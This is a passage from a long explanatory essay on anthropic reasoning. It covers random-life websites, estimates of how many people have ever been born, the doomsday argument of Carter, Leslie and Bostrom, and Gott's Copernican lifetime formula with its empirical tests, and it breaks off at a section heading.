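# Being born at a random point in human history: thought experiments, the doomsday argument and the choice of reference class

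## Drawing one life from everyone who has ever lived

Thought experiments about being born at a random point in human history use a lottery in which everyone who has ever lived, or everyone who ever will, has the same chance of being picked. Some people use the lottery to picture an ordinary life in the past. Since 1983 philosophers and physicists have also used it to argue about the future, and some conclude that humanity may end sooner than we tend to think. They call this kind of reasoning, about observers and their place in the world, "anthropic".

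Any Human Ever, a website that appeared in 2026, generates random lives from the human past. When a visitor presses a button, the program draws a year of birth, then a place, then the course of a life. Johnson (2026), in *Any Human Ever*, a blog post named after the site, quotes the maker as wanting to find out what a life drawn at random from all of human history would look like. Alvy (2026), in *Éste es un mundo cruel, pero tenemos suerte de estar vivos*, counts 103 sources and 54 tables in the site's database, on population, disease, diet, work, war and much else. Alvy's first draw was a child in Neolithic Africa who died at three. The second, in Central America in 273 BCE, died at birth. The third, born in China in 1657, married and lived to 56.

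Users have complained about the biographies. One gave a man born in Korea in 1999 the village and diet of a peasant from centuries earlier. Others had people in fifteenth-century Italy dying of plague in years without a large outbreak, and some citations led to works on other subjects. The maker, who built the site largely with AI tools, conceded that it contains errors and explained that some arise from combining separate statistics. For example, one table may give the share of people who died before 15 and another the share who died in accidents, but the number of children who died in accidents then has to be guessed. Where no dataset covered a point, AI models supplied the figure.

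One user mistakenly objected that the share of women who married could not be 96% if 44% died before the age of 15. The 96% refers only to women who reached adulthood, so the two percentages describe different groups.

Users also complained about the birth years, which matter more here than the invented details. Many had expected mostly modern people, but the site kept giving them ancient and medieval ones. One user recalled getting about 17 people born before 1500 in some 20 draws. Whether this is a fault depends on how many people were born in each period.

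### How many births, and when

The usual figures come from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation in Washington. According to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 117 billion humans had been born by 2022. The method is simple. PRB takes an estimate of world population at a series of dates, assumes steady growth between them, applies a birth rate to each stretch and adds up the births. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, purely for convenience. Dividing PRB's births for each era by its total gives these shares:

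| Period | Births (billions) | Share of all births | Share born by the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190,000–8000 BCE | 9.0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 8000 BCE–1 CE | 46.0 | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| 1–1200 | 26.6 | 22.7% | 69.7% |
| 1200–1650 | 12.8 | 10.9% | 80.7% |
| 1650–1750 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 83.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 4.0 | 3.5% | 86.8% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.9 | 2.5% | 89.3% |
| 1900–1950 | 3.4 | 2.9% | 92.2% |
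| 1950–2000 | 6.1 | 5.2% | 97.4% |
| 2000–2022 | 3.1 | 2.6% | 100% |

The people alive in 2022 made up 6.8% of the total.

The Veil of History, a website much like Any Human Ever, takes its birth figures directly from PRB. It puts 81% of births before 1650, which agrees with the table. It also puts 94% before 1900, but the correct figure is 89.3%, and on PRB's numbers the share does not reach 94% until the 1960s. The error changes the general picture little, but it reduces the share of people born since 1900 from 10.7% to 6%.

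The Veil of History estimates where a random person would have lived by dividing each era's births among regions according to their share of the population at the time. This undercounts births in any region whose birth rate was above average. The program repeats the calculation 4,000 times with random noise added, more of it for older eras, to get a range for each region. Nearly all of the ten most likely lives are those of farmers in Asia.

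The running total of births passes 58.5 billion, half of 117 billion, in the second century CE, at about the year 190 if population grew smoothly between PRB's dates. So the median human was born a little over 1,800 years ago. The median is this early, despite how fast population has grown, because the ancient period was long and PRB assumes a very high birth rate for it. About 141 million babies were born each year between 2010 and 2022, compared with an average of under 6 million between 8000 BCE and 1 CE. A random draw is therefore about 25 times as likely to land on a given recent year as on an average early one. But the early period lasted 8,000 years, and PRB assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people during it, compared with 17 in 2022.

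The user who got 17 of 20 draws from before 1500 had an ordinary result, if PRB's birth rates are right. By PRB's count, roughly 77% of all births came before that year, so 20 draws should contain about 15 such births on average, and 17 or more will turn up nearly three times in ten.

PRB's birth rates may well be too high. In a population of constant size, the yearly birth rate equals one divided by life expectancy, so 80 births per 1,000 people means an average life of 12.5 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), an attempt to reproduce PRB's total, found no documented population in which life expectancy stayed that low for long. It assumes 24 years for farming peoples, or about 42 births per 1,000, and estimates that 66 billion people have been born, with a plausible range of about 54 to 83 billion. This moves the median birth to about 1121 CE, more than nine centuries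 later than on PRB's figures. Only about 61% of births then fall before 1500, and the chance that 17 or more of 20 draws would do so is about one in fifty. That probability depends heavily on the assumed birth rate, and it is a poor test of the website because people with unusual draws are the ones who complain.

Fabiano and Clare (2023) raise the same doubt in *The scope of human experience*, research notes for the book *What We Owe the Future*. They put average life expectancy at over 30 years among hunter-gatherers and at 28 in ancient Greece and Rome. PRB suspects that its method counts too few births, because assuming steady growth between two dates may understate the average population in a period of booms and crashes. The critics seem to have the better case. A larger population might add something to the early totals, but a realistic life expectancy cuts them roughly in half.

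The choice of method alone can also change the estimate substantially. In Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, two ways of adding up the same population data give 93 billion and more than 140 billion. The Veil of History treats the totals for each era as relatively reliable and the split between regions as the uncertain part, which overstates the reliability of the totals. Its model adds noise around PRB's figures, so it cannot correct a birth rate that is too high in every early era. The most commonly quoted figure, 117 billion, is fine as an order of magnitude.

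### Births, years lived and calendar years

Drawing a birth is only one way to pick a random point in history. In a toy example, the world lasts 1,000 years, with an early age of 900 years and a late age of 100. In the early age, 90 people are born and each lives for 20 years. In the late age, 60 people are born and each lives for 60 years.

The same history gives three different chances of landing in the late age, all correct, depending on what is drawn at random. For a calendar year, the chance is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. For a birth, it is 60 in 150, or 40%. For a year of somebody's life, it is 67%, because the early people lived 1,800 years between them and the late people lived 3,600.

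The same is true of real history. The next table compares PRB's birth figures with the total years lived, which Fabiano and Clare calculated by multiplying the births in each period by estimated life expectancy. Their count stops at 2020 and PRB's at 2022, which makes no visible difference.

| Period | Share of calendar years | Share of births (PRB) | Share of years lived (Fabiano and Clare) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
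| Before 8000 BCE | 94.8% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| 8000 BCE–1650 | 5.0% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| 1650–1950 | 0.16% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Since 1950 | 0.04% | 7.8% | 15.1% |

A traveller who stepped out of a time machine in a random year would almost certainly meet hunter-gatherers, and very few of them. A random birth most likely falls in the age of farming. Sampling by years lived roughly doubles the weight of the period since 1950, because people now live so much longer. (The 15.1% includes years that people alive today have still to live.)

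Whether to draw births or years lived depends on the question. Drawing births shows what usually happened to a human being, though a large share of the results will be dead infants. If the question is what human experience has mostly consisted of, it is better to draw years lived, which gives almost no weight to a baby who died in its first week. Any Human Ever is meant to give a random life, so it should draw births. The program picks the year first, which worried some users, but every birth still has the same chance overall as long as each year's chance is proportional to the number of births in it and each place's chance is proportional to the births there in that year. A visitor who redraws until somebody interesting turns up is more likely to bias the sample.

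### Three questions for one lottery

The websites try to show what a typical life in the past was like. Random Lives, the project that produced the 66 billion estimate, does this with 250 invented biographies. A program samples the year and place of birth from population data and the length of life from mortality tables. Where no dataset exists, as for the religion or occupation of a girl born in southern India in 323, a language model provides plausible odds and the program samples from those. Almost half of the 250 people die before the age of five. The project's maker suggests that the most common human life may be that of an Indian boy who died in infancy between 500 and 1500.

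Drawing a life this way raises no philosophical problem, however rough the data. The set of past births is fixed, even though most were never recorded, and a computer actually makes the draw, using odds its programmer set. If the odds are wrong, better demography will correct them. The result also tells us nothing about the future, because the program would draw the same lives with the same frequencies whether humanity died out next year or lasted another million years.

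A related question is which era you would choose to be born in if you did not know who you would be. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that we judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it, and argued that we would then want the highest average well-being. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing even the odds of being any particular person. He thought they would look after the worst-off. Obama (2016), in *Commencement Address at Howard University*, applied the idea to history, arguing that someone who had to pick a moment to be born without knowing their nationality, race, sex or wealth would pick the present. He repeated the thought at a Democratic Party event in New York a month later.

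In this version the chooser picks the era, and chance works only within it. The number of people who lived in each century therefore makes no difference, though it almost entirely determines the results on the websites. Other details of the lottery, such as the starting age, matter a good deal. *The best year*, a May 2026 post on Seth's Blog, asks which year you would choose if you were to wake up as a random 25-year-old. For most of history about half of all people died in childhood, so starting at 25 makes the past look much better than it does if you have to be born into it. With either starting age, the answer depends on what you think makes a life good, and it gives no reason to expect a longer or shorter human future.

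Philosophers disagree about what your own place in history is evidence for, and it is easy to start on this question without noticing. After a run of draws on Any Human Ever, Alvy reflects on how extremely improbable it is to be alive and well at the height of civilisation, but it is unclear in what sense this is improbable. A computer that draws from 117 billion births will pick someone now living about once in 15 tries, but Alvy was not picked this way and was already alive before the draws began.

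If we ask what follows from our own position, the list has to include people who have not been born yet, and we do not know how many there will be. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births, which for someone born today is roughly 117 billion on PRB's count. The reference class is the set of people, or of observers more generally, from which we reason as if we had been drawn at random. For the websites, it is every human born so far. For an argument about the future, someone has to decide who belongs in the class, and philosophers have not agreed on how.

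### The two urns

The standard model for learning from a random draw uses two urns that look alike from the outside. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the urns and sets it in front of you. You reach in without looking and take out ball number 7. Which urn did it come from?

Before the draw, each urn had a probability of one half. That is the prior, the probability you give to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. Next comes the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. From the small urn, the chance of drawing number 7 is 1 in 10. From the large urn it is 1 in 1,000,000. What you want is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

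posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (total probability of the evidence)

The total in the second bracket is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. For the small urn this comes to

(1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

so you should be all but certain that the urn in front of you holds ten balls.

Working in odds is often quicker. The odds after the draw equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn. This also makes it easy to see how a hypothesis can remain improbable despite strong evidence if its prior probability was low enough. Suppose the urn had been chosen by a lottery that gave the small urn one chance in a million, instead of by a coin toss. Drawing the number 7 would still multiply the odds by 100,000, but the probability of the small urn would rise only to about 9%.

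The likelihoods depend just as much on how the ball was drawn. A random draw from the large urn will rarely produce a number as low as 7, so drawing one is evidence against the large urn. If a helper had instead looked into the urn, set aside every ball numbered above ten, and handed you one of the rest at random, a 7 would be equally likely from either urn. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would not change. The program Any Human Ever likewise draws only from people who have already been born, so a life from 715 or from 1963 is exactly as likely under a short human future as under a long one.

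Now let the balls stand for all the humans who will ever be born, numbered in order of birth. The small urn stands for a history that ends soon, and the large urn for one in which vastly more people are born. Your birth rank is the number on your ball. In the doomsday argument, the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie reason from that number much as we do from the 7, and conclude that a rank of about 117 billion should raise our probability that few humans will come after us.

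## Carter and Leslie's argument from birth rank, 1983 to 1996

Brandon Carter came to the argument through cosmology. In the early 1970s he used the name "anthropic principle" for a rule for taking our own position into account when we interpret what we observe. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, contrasts it with two habits he thought mistaken. Some physicists reason as if we lived at a random point in space and time, and other people give no probability to any position except their own. Carter's rule spreads the probability evenly over all observers comparable with ourselves. He left open whether everyone should count equally, and wondered whether a great physicist deserves more weight than a child who dies before learning to count.

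In a 1983 paper for the Royal Society, Carter applied the rule to the evolution of intelligence. Our species appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, most observers would live near young stars. If it usually took far longer, nearly every planet's star would burn out first, and intelligence would typically appear late on the few planets where it evolved. Our late arrival fits the slow case, and Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are rare.

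The same rule, applied within human history, makes it unlikely that we were born exceptionally early. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, Carter (2007) therefore expects that the number of people still to be born will not greatly exceed the number born so far. He dates his first prediction of this kind to about 25 years earlier and cites the 1983 paper for it. But in *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) reports that Carter was the first to find the argument and did not publish it. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, refer to "largely unpublished lectures". Carter most likely presented the argument in lectures and published little more than the method.

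John Leslie was the first to set the argument out clearly in print, in 1989. He had heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, who also supplied the word "doomsday". Carter disliked the name, since his own version is about fewer future births, which could result from a gentle decline in population as well as from a catastrophe. At the recent rate of about 141 million births a year, it would take some 830 years for another 117 billion people to be born. If the number of births halved every century instead, only about 20 billion more people would ever be born, however long the decline went on.

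Around 1980 Carter compared three futures for world population: continued growth, a plateau at some sustainable level, and a rise followed by a long fall. He thought the third was the most realistic. He pointed out that by 2007 the yearly increase in population had begun to shrink. This counts against runaway growth, but it would also happen if population were levelling off, so it does little to confirm the argument. Carter called the argument's prediction almost redundant, because environmental limits led him to expect the same thing.

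The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published a version of the argument in 1989, the same year as Leslie. Kopf and colleagues count it as an independent discovery. Bostrom is less sure and suggests that Nielsen too may have got the idea from Tipler.

### The emerald story

Leslie needed to persuade readers that they could treat their own place in history like the number on a ball. He imagined an experiment in which three people each receive an emerald and, several centuries later, five thousand other people each receive one. He asked which of the two centuries you should believe you are living in if you know the whole plan and have an emerald, but don't know the century.

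Leslie answers that you should bet on the later century (quoted and criticised in Burock 2025, *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*). Of the 5,003 recipients, 5,000 live in the later century, so the probability of winning is 5,000/5,003, or about 99.94%. If every recipient makes this bet, 5,000 win and three lose.

People sometimes object to the doomsday argument that a Cro-Magnon could have used it and would have been wrong. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replies that a good probabilistic method can still mislead the few people who are in an exceptional position. If every person in history bets that at least a tenth of all births came before their own, nine in ten will win.

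Leslie uses the story to argue that you can reason as if someone had drawn you at random from the 5,003 recipients, although nobody did. He also uses it to argue that it does not matter when the recipients live. The five thousand later recipients do not exist yet in the earlier century, but this seems no reason to leave them out of the count. If Leslie is right on both points, you can count people not yet born when you consider your position among all humans.

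The person with the emerald is sure that both groups exist but unsure of the date, whereas we know the date but are unsure whether the later, larger group will ever exist. The emerald case would match ours more closely if sealed instructions, written before the experiment began, ordered either five thousand emeralds for the later century or none, and you thought the two equally likely. You then learn that you live in the earlier century. Every recipient lives there if there is no later batch, but only three in 5,003 do if there is one. By Leslie's reasoning, the odds are now about 1,668 to 1 that no more emeralds will follow. You can accept the original bet and still refuse this one, because the original did not require anyone to infer how many recipients there would be.

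The inference looks stranger still if nobody has written any instructions and the organisers will decide by tossing a fair coin next year. Living in the earlier century would then count as strong evidence about how the coin will land. Leslie (1999) makes some allowance for such cases in *Risking human extinction*, accepting that the argument may hold only in a weakened form because the world is probably indeterministic, meaning that the present does not fully determine the future. If nothing has yet settled how many humans there will be, there is no definite total for us to be early in. Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism weakens the argument.

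Burock objects that the story does not depend on its being about people. If there are three green balls in one group and five thousand in another, and you hold a green ball of unknown origin, it feels just as natural to say that it came from the larger group, again with probability 5,000/5,003. Burock thinks the real difficulty in both cases is that nobody has specified how the selection works. Leslie could welcome the comparison, because he wants us to treat people like balls. But we can sometimes find out how a ball was selected, and this may change our conclusion, as it did with the helper who removed all the high-numbered balls from the large urn. It is hard to see what we could find out about a birth rank that would be equivalent.

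### Dividing by N

Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live, and R your own birth rank. You begin with a prior P(N) for each possible total. The likelihood of your rank is then taken to be

P(R | N) = 1/N if R is no greater than N, and 0 otherwise.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) derives this from the principle of indifference, according to which possibilities deserve equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. With N people there are N ranks, so each gets 1/N. Bayes' theorem then gives, for every total N that is at least R,

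P(N | R) = (P(N) ÷ N) ÷ (the sum of P(n) ÷ n over all totals n ≥ R).

You rule out every total smaller than your birth rank, divide the prior probability of each remaining total N by N, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Believers and sceptics must both rule out the small totals, since more people than that have already been born. The doomsday shift comes from dividing by N.

The formula requires only your birth order to be random, but even that is awkward because, as Kopf and colleagues point out, someone reading their paper knows English and so is most unlikely to have been the first human. They accept a reply that Leslie took from Carter, that the observer should be described only by characteristics unconnected with birth order. This condition is hard to meet, since almost anything you know about the world around you indicates roughly when you live.

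Bostrom works an example with two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, diseases, asteroids and so on leads you to give the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. The larger total is a thousand times the smaller, so dividing by N cuts its weight a thousand times as much:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.98

Your probability for the smaller total has risen from 5% to 98%. Bostrom took our rank to be about 60 billion, roughly half of PRB's figure, but the answer is the same for any rank up to 200 billion, because the formula uses the rank only as a cut-off. Uncertainty about ancient birth rates therefore has little effect here, provided we are sure that fewer than 200 billion people have been born.

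The prior matters a great deal. With the same two totals:

| Prior for 200 billion | Posterior for 200 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |

Olum (2000), a critic of the argument, notes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the smaller total becomes nearly certain unless its prior probability was around one in a thousand or less. This result depends on how far apart the totals are. If the larger total were 400 billion, twice the smaller, a prior of 5% would rise only to 9.5%.

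Considering only two possible totals also exaggerates the effect. If we add a middle total of 2 trillion and give the three totals priors of 5%, 15% and 80%, from smallest to largest, the posteriors are 76%, 23% and 1%. The largest total still becomes very unlikely, but the middle one, which is ten times the smallest, has a probability of nearly one in four.

Kopf and colleagues consider a range of totals, N, with priors proportional to 1/Nˢ. A larger s makes large totals less probable at the outset, and dividing by N raises s by one. The table below applies their formulas to a case in which N is at most a million times the number of people born so far, and gives the expected total as a multiple of that number.

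| Prior | After striking out totals below our rank | After dividing by N as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All totals equally likely (s = 0) | 500,000 | 72,000 |
| s = 1.5 | 1,000 | 3 |
| s = 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Someone who starts from the flat prior should still expect an immense future after accepting the argument, while someone who starts from s = 3 already expected a short one. According to Kopf and colleagues, the conclusion that the end is near depends on the argument only if s is between about 1 and 2. The 98% in Bostrom's example is not typical.

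Carter's own reasoning may lead to a smaller shift than the urn example does. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* reconstructs it from the worked examples in the 1983 paper, in which Carter always compares rival theories. Suppose that a fraction x of all species like ours die out after 200 billion people, and the rest after 200 trillion. If you were certain that x was one half, your birth rank would leave the chance of an early end at 50%. If you thought every value of x equally likely, the chance would rise from 50% to about 86%. If you thought x was probably close to either 0 or 1, it could reach about 97%, compared with 99.9% in the simple calculation.

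On this reading, an early birth rank is evidence about how such species usually fare, but not about whether ours will be luckier than most. This seems more sensible than using the rank to predict a fair coin toss. But Carter never published the calculation, and his later statements of the argument are too brief to show whether he had it in mind.

### A shift in probability

Leslie insisted that the argument does not show that doom will come soon. It raises whatever probability of early doom you started with, but if you were extremely confident of a long future, you may still be fairly confident afterwards. In *The end is nigh*, an article in Times Higher Education, Leslie (1996) first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the argument. This multiplies the odds by about 13, compared with a thousand in Bostrom's example. Leslie called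 the 5% a "guesstimate" and gave no calculation for the 40%, so the second figure is best read as a judgement too.

The prior has to come from outside the argument, which is why so much of Leslie's work is about particular dangers. In *The end of the world*, Leslie (1996) surveys threats from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. He hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce such risks. The argument does not make that work pointless. In Bostrom's example, cutting the prior risk from 5% to 1% would raise the chance of the larger population from about 2% to 9%, even after the argument's shift toward doom.

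The total in the formula counts births, so it can stay small without anyone dying young. The argument therefore doesn't give us reason to expect an early death, though people often misread it that way. In the example, 83 billion more people have to be born before the total reaches 200 billion. At the recent rate this would take almost 600 years, and by then everyone now alive will be dead whichever hypothesis is true.

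Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver made a more careful version of the complaint in 1998. They suggested numbering the minutes of your life from the moment you first learn of the argument and treating the present minute as a random one. By that reasoning, if you have just heard of the argument, you should apparently expect to die before you finish reading their article.

Bostrom answers that they have left out the prior probability. The chance that a healthy adult will die in the next half-hour is perhaps one in ten million, and a thousandfold increase would still leave it at one in ten thousand. He doubts that even this increase is justified, because we know a great deal about how long other people live. Most minutes of human life belong to people who live for many years, so finding yourself in any minute at all is evidence that you are one of them. This offsets the evidence for a short life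 that comes from the minute being an early one. We have no comparable record of how long other intelligent species last.

### What the argument takes for granted

*Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, called the argument a case of "probabilistic illusion" that rests on hidden assumptions. The arithmetic is sound, and disputes since the early 1990s have mostly concerned three premises needed to set up the calculation.

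Using a likelihood of 1/N means treating your birth rank as if it were drawn at random. Bostrom, who thinks the argument fails, explains why this is harder to justify for a birth rank than for a numbered ball from an urn. You can draw a ball before reading its number, and then ask what you should have believed in between. It is difficult to describe such a moment for a birth rank, because you would have to know everything relevant about nuclear weapons and asteroids but have no idea how many humans came before you.

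Bostrom imagines that scientists discover a million other intelligent species, so that we no longer know our rank among all observers. This fails because we would still know our rank within our own species. Leslie's emerald story avoids this problem only because you don't know the date in it.

The argument also requires choosing the class to draw from. Leslie counted humans, but he was willing to include or exclude much-altered descendants, depending on what one wanted to predict. If they are excluded, a small total number of humans might mean only that our descendants had changed too much to be counted.

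Finally, the argument assumes that your existence is not evidence for a larger population. It treats 5% and 95% as the right priors for someone who knows that they exist but does not yet know their rank. If you were a thousand times as likely to exist in a history with a thousand times as many people, that factor would cancel the division by N, and the probability of the smaller total would return to 5%.

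## Gott's argument from a random moment, 1993 onwards

Whereas Carter and Leslie reasoned from a person's place in the order of births, J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reasoned from a moment in time, so his method can be applied to walls and musicals as well as to species. The method began with his visit to the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott (1997) explains in *A grim reckoning* that the date of the visit depended on a student's holiday, not on the Wall's history. There was therefore a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life.

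At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott set out the general argument in Nature in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), and raised the confidence level to 95%. Let f be the fraction of a thing's life that has already passed. If you observe it at a random moment, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. The future is (1 − f)/f times as long as the past, which comes to 39 at the first limit and 1/39 at the second. Hence

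past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39, with 95% probability.

The same reasoning gives the chance that something will last at least another Y times its present age:

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott argues that anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and one chance in ten of lasting at least another nine times as long. This assumes that we are not observing it at a special time, which Gott calls the Copernican principle because Copernicus argued that we do not occupy a special place in the universe.

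*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the formula gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott was struck by how well this fits the record of other species. Gott (2007) writes in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that mammal species last two million years on average, and that if we are a typical one, our 95% range is 50,000 to 7.4 million years. The upper limits nearly agree partly by luck, because the mammal estimate assumes a constant risk of extinction and so stays the same however old the species is. For a species a million years old, Gott's formula would give an upper limit of 39 million years, while the mammal estimate would still give 7.4 million.

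Gott worried more about human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993 and so had between 10 months and 1,248 years left. If it ended early, we would be stuck on one planet, exposed to the risks that drive other mammal species extinct. Gott therefore wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars as soon as possible.

### Years or births

The formula works for any quantity that accumulates. If we replace 200,000 years with 117 billion births, it gives between 3 billion and 4.6 trillion more births. At 130 million births a year, that is between 23 and 35,000 years, which is very different from the first forecast.

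| | Random moment | Random birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% range for the human future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,000 years |
| Even chance of lasting at least | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| Chance of lasting another 5,100 years | 97.5% | 15% |
| Chance of lasting another 35,000 years | 85% | 2.5% |

The two forecasts disagree because the birth rate has not been constant. Spread evenly over 200,000 years, 117 billion births would be 585,000 a year. The present rate is about 220 times that, so at this rate a given multiple of past births takes about 1/220 as long to reach as the same multiple of past years. The forecasts would match only if the birth rate fell to its historical average.

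Gott accepts in the 1997 article that a random person is likely to live in a crowded century. In the same article he reasons from births when he puts our chance of colonising the Galaxy at about one in a billion, because he argues that we would then be among the first billionth of all humans. He also says in the abstract of the 1993 paper that he assumes only that you are a random intelligent observer, but a random observer is at a random moment only if the population stays constant. If we accept Gott's premise, it supports the second column of the table, and we have to give up the reassuring minimum of 5,100 years.

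In June 2026 news sites reported that humanity has at most another 17,100 years. Antipov (2026), in *У человечества осталось 17 100 лет* ("Humanity has 17,100 years left"), took the figure from Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, which gives the following calculation. There is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% of all people. If you are not, the total can be at most 20 times the 117 billion born so far, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting those already born leaves 2.223 trillion people, who would take exactly 17,100 years to be born at 130 million births a year.

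So the figure does come from the argument about births. It is about half of the 35,000 years above because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end, whereas Gott's interval puts 2.5% at each end. It is also an upper limit, which the headlines did not make very clear. On the same assumptions, there is an even chance that the last birth will come within 900 years. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, which assumes a slightly higher birth rate, gives a 50% range of 295 to 2,659 years. All these figures assume a constant number of births per year. If births decline, the same number of people will be spread over a longer time.

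### The prior behind the formula

Gott starts from the probability of seeing a thing at a given fraction of its life and derives the probability of its total lifetime given its age. Under Bayes' theorem, this step requires a prior for the lifetime, as P. Buch pointed out in a letter to Nature in 1994. Gott replied with a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended this prior in 1939 for a positive quantity of unknown size. It makes a lifetime of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 10 to 100 years or 100 to 1,000 years.

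If you come upon the thing at a random moment of its life, the likelihood of any particular age t is 1/T, just as the likelihood of a birth rank was 1/N. Prior times likelihood is then 1/T². Rescaled to add up to 1 over all lifetimes longer than t, this becomes

P(T | t) = t/T²

and the chance that T exceeds (1 + Y) × t is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

In Jeffreys's example, a traveller arrives in an unknown town, sees a tram numbered 100 and tries to estimate how many trams there are, assuming that they are numbered from 1 upwards. The 1/T prior gives an even chance that there are 200 or more and a 10% chance that there are 1,000 or more. Gott gets the same numbers by supposing that the traveller is equally likely to see a tram from the first or the second half of the fleet.

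The weak point is the prior, whose total probability is infinite, though many statisticians accept this as long as the posterior adds up to 1. In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, Yann Benétreau-Dupin raises the deeper objection that we should not be able to learn the size of the human future from knowing nothing about it. Dropping the assumption that we are typical does not help, because the formula still gives a prediction even if we assume that we live very early in human history. Benétreau-Dupin therefore blames the use of a single precise prior. Someone who knows nothing about the total number of humans has no reason to think it exactly as likely to lie between 200 and 400 billion as between 200 and 400 trillion.

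The proposed replacement is a set of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, one for every γ greater than 1. You update each by Bayes' theorem and accept only the predictions that all of them give. According to Benétreau-Dupin, the 95% upper bound on N grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the set as a whole gives no prediction.

This is a mistake. By the paper's formula, the upper bound for each prior is 20^(1/γ) times our birth rank, which is 4.5 times the rank when γ is 2 and 15 times when γ is 1.1. It never exceeds 20 times the rank, the same bound that lies behind the 17,100 years. The total is therefore probably below 2.34 trillion under every prior in the set.

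The conclusion would hold if the set also contained priors that are flat up to some enormous total M and zero beyond it. The bound rises with M, and M can be as large as you like, so no bound holds for all the priors. But the conclusion then depends on including those priors. Someone who thinks them unreasonable will still get a forecast, and an appeal to ignorance does not determine how wide the set should be.

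### Broadway shows and world leaders

Gott has always stressed that the rule can be tested. On 27 May 1993, the day the Nature paper came out, Gott took the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in the New Yorker and telephoned the theatres to ask how long each had been running. By 2007, Gott reports, 40 had closed, all within the rule's 95% range. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, open for 24 days, ran for another 765, which is 32 times as long and near the range's upper limit.

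If the ranges really have a 95% chance of being right, about two of the 40 should have missed, and a perfect score will turn up about one time in eight. A larger test gives a better idea of the error rate. There were 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day in 1993. By July 2003 the formula had been right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.6%. (Gott counted some leaders still in office as successes, on the assumption that none would serve past the age of 100.)

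These results are respectable, but outcomes easily fall within such wide ranges. In 1993 the mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please applied the formula to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years, and predicted that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more. It lost office 3.6 years later. For President Clinton, 127 days into the job, the formula gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott also used the constitutional rules and the record of earlier presidents to calculate a range of 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left 2,795 days later. Gott accepts that estimates from such records are often more precise, and recommends the formula for cases where there are none.

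The physicist Carlton Caves thought that the tests checked the wrong part of the prediction. Gott had forecast in 1993 that the journal *Nature* would continue for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, and Caves (2000) points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that anyone could have given a similarly huge range and been right. The rule's weakness is that it gives high probabilities to very long futures. By the end of November 1999 *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and the rule gave it one chance in five of running for at least another 68 years. No theatre producer would have put the chance that high. The show closed 285 days later, though one closing proves little.

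In 1996 Gott gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 95% chance of winning it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that under Gott's rule they had only a 10% chance of winning by then. Assuming that all 30 teams were equally good would have given 26%.

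### Caves's dogs

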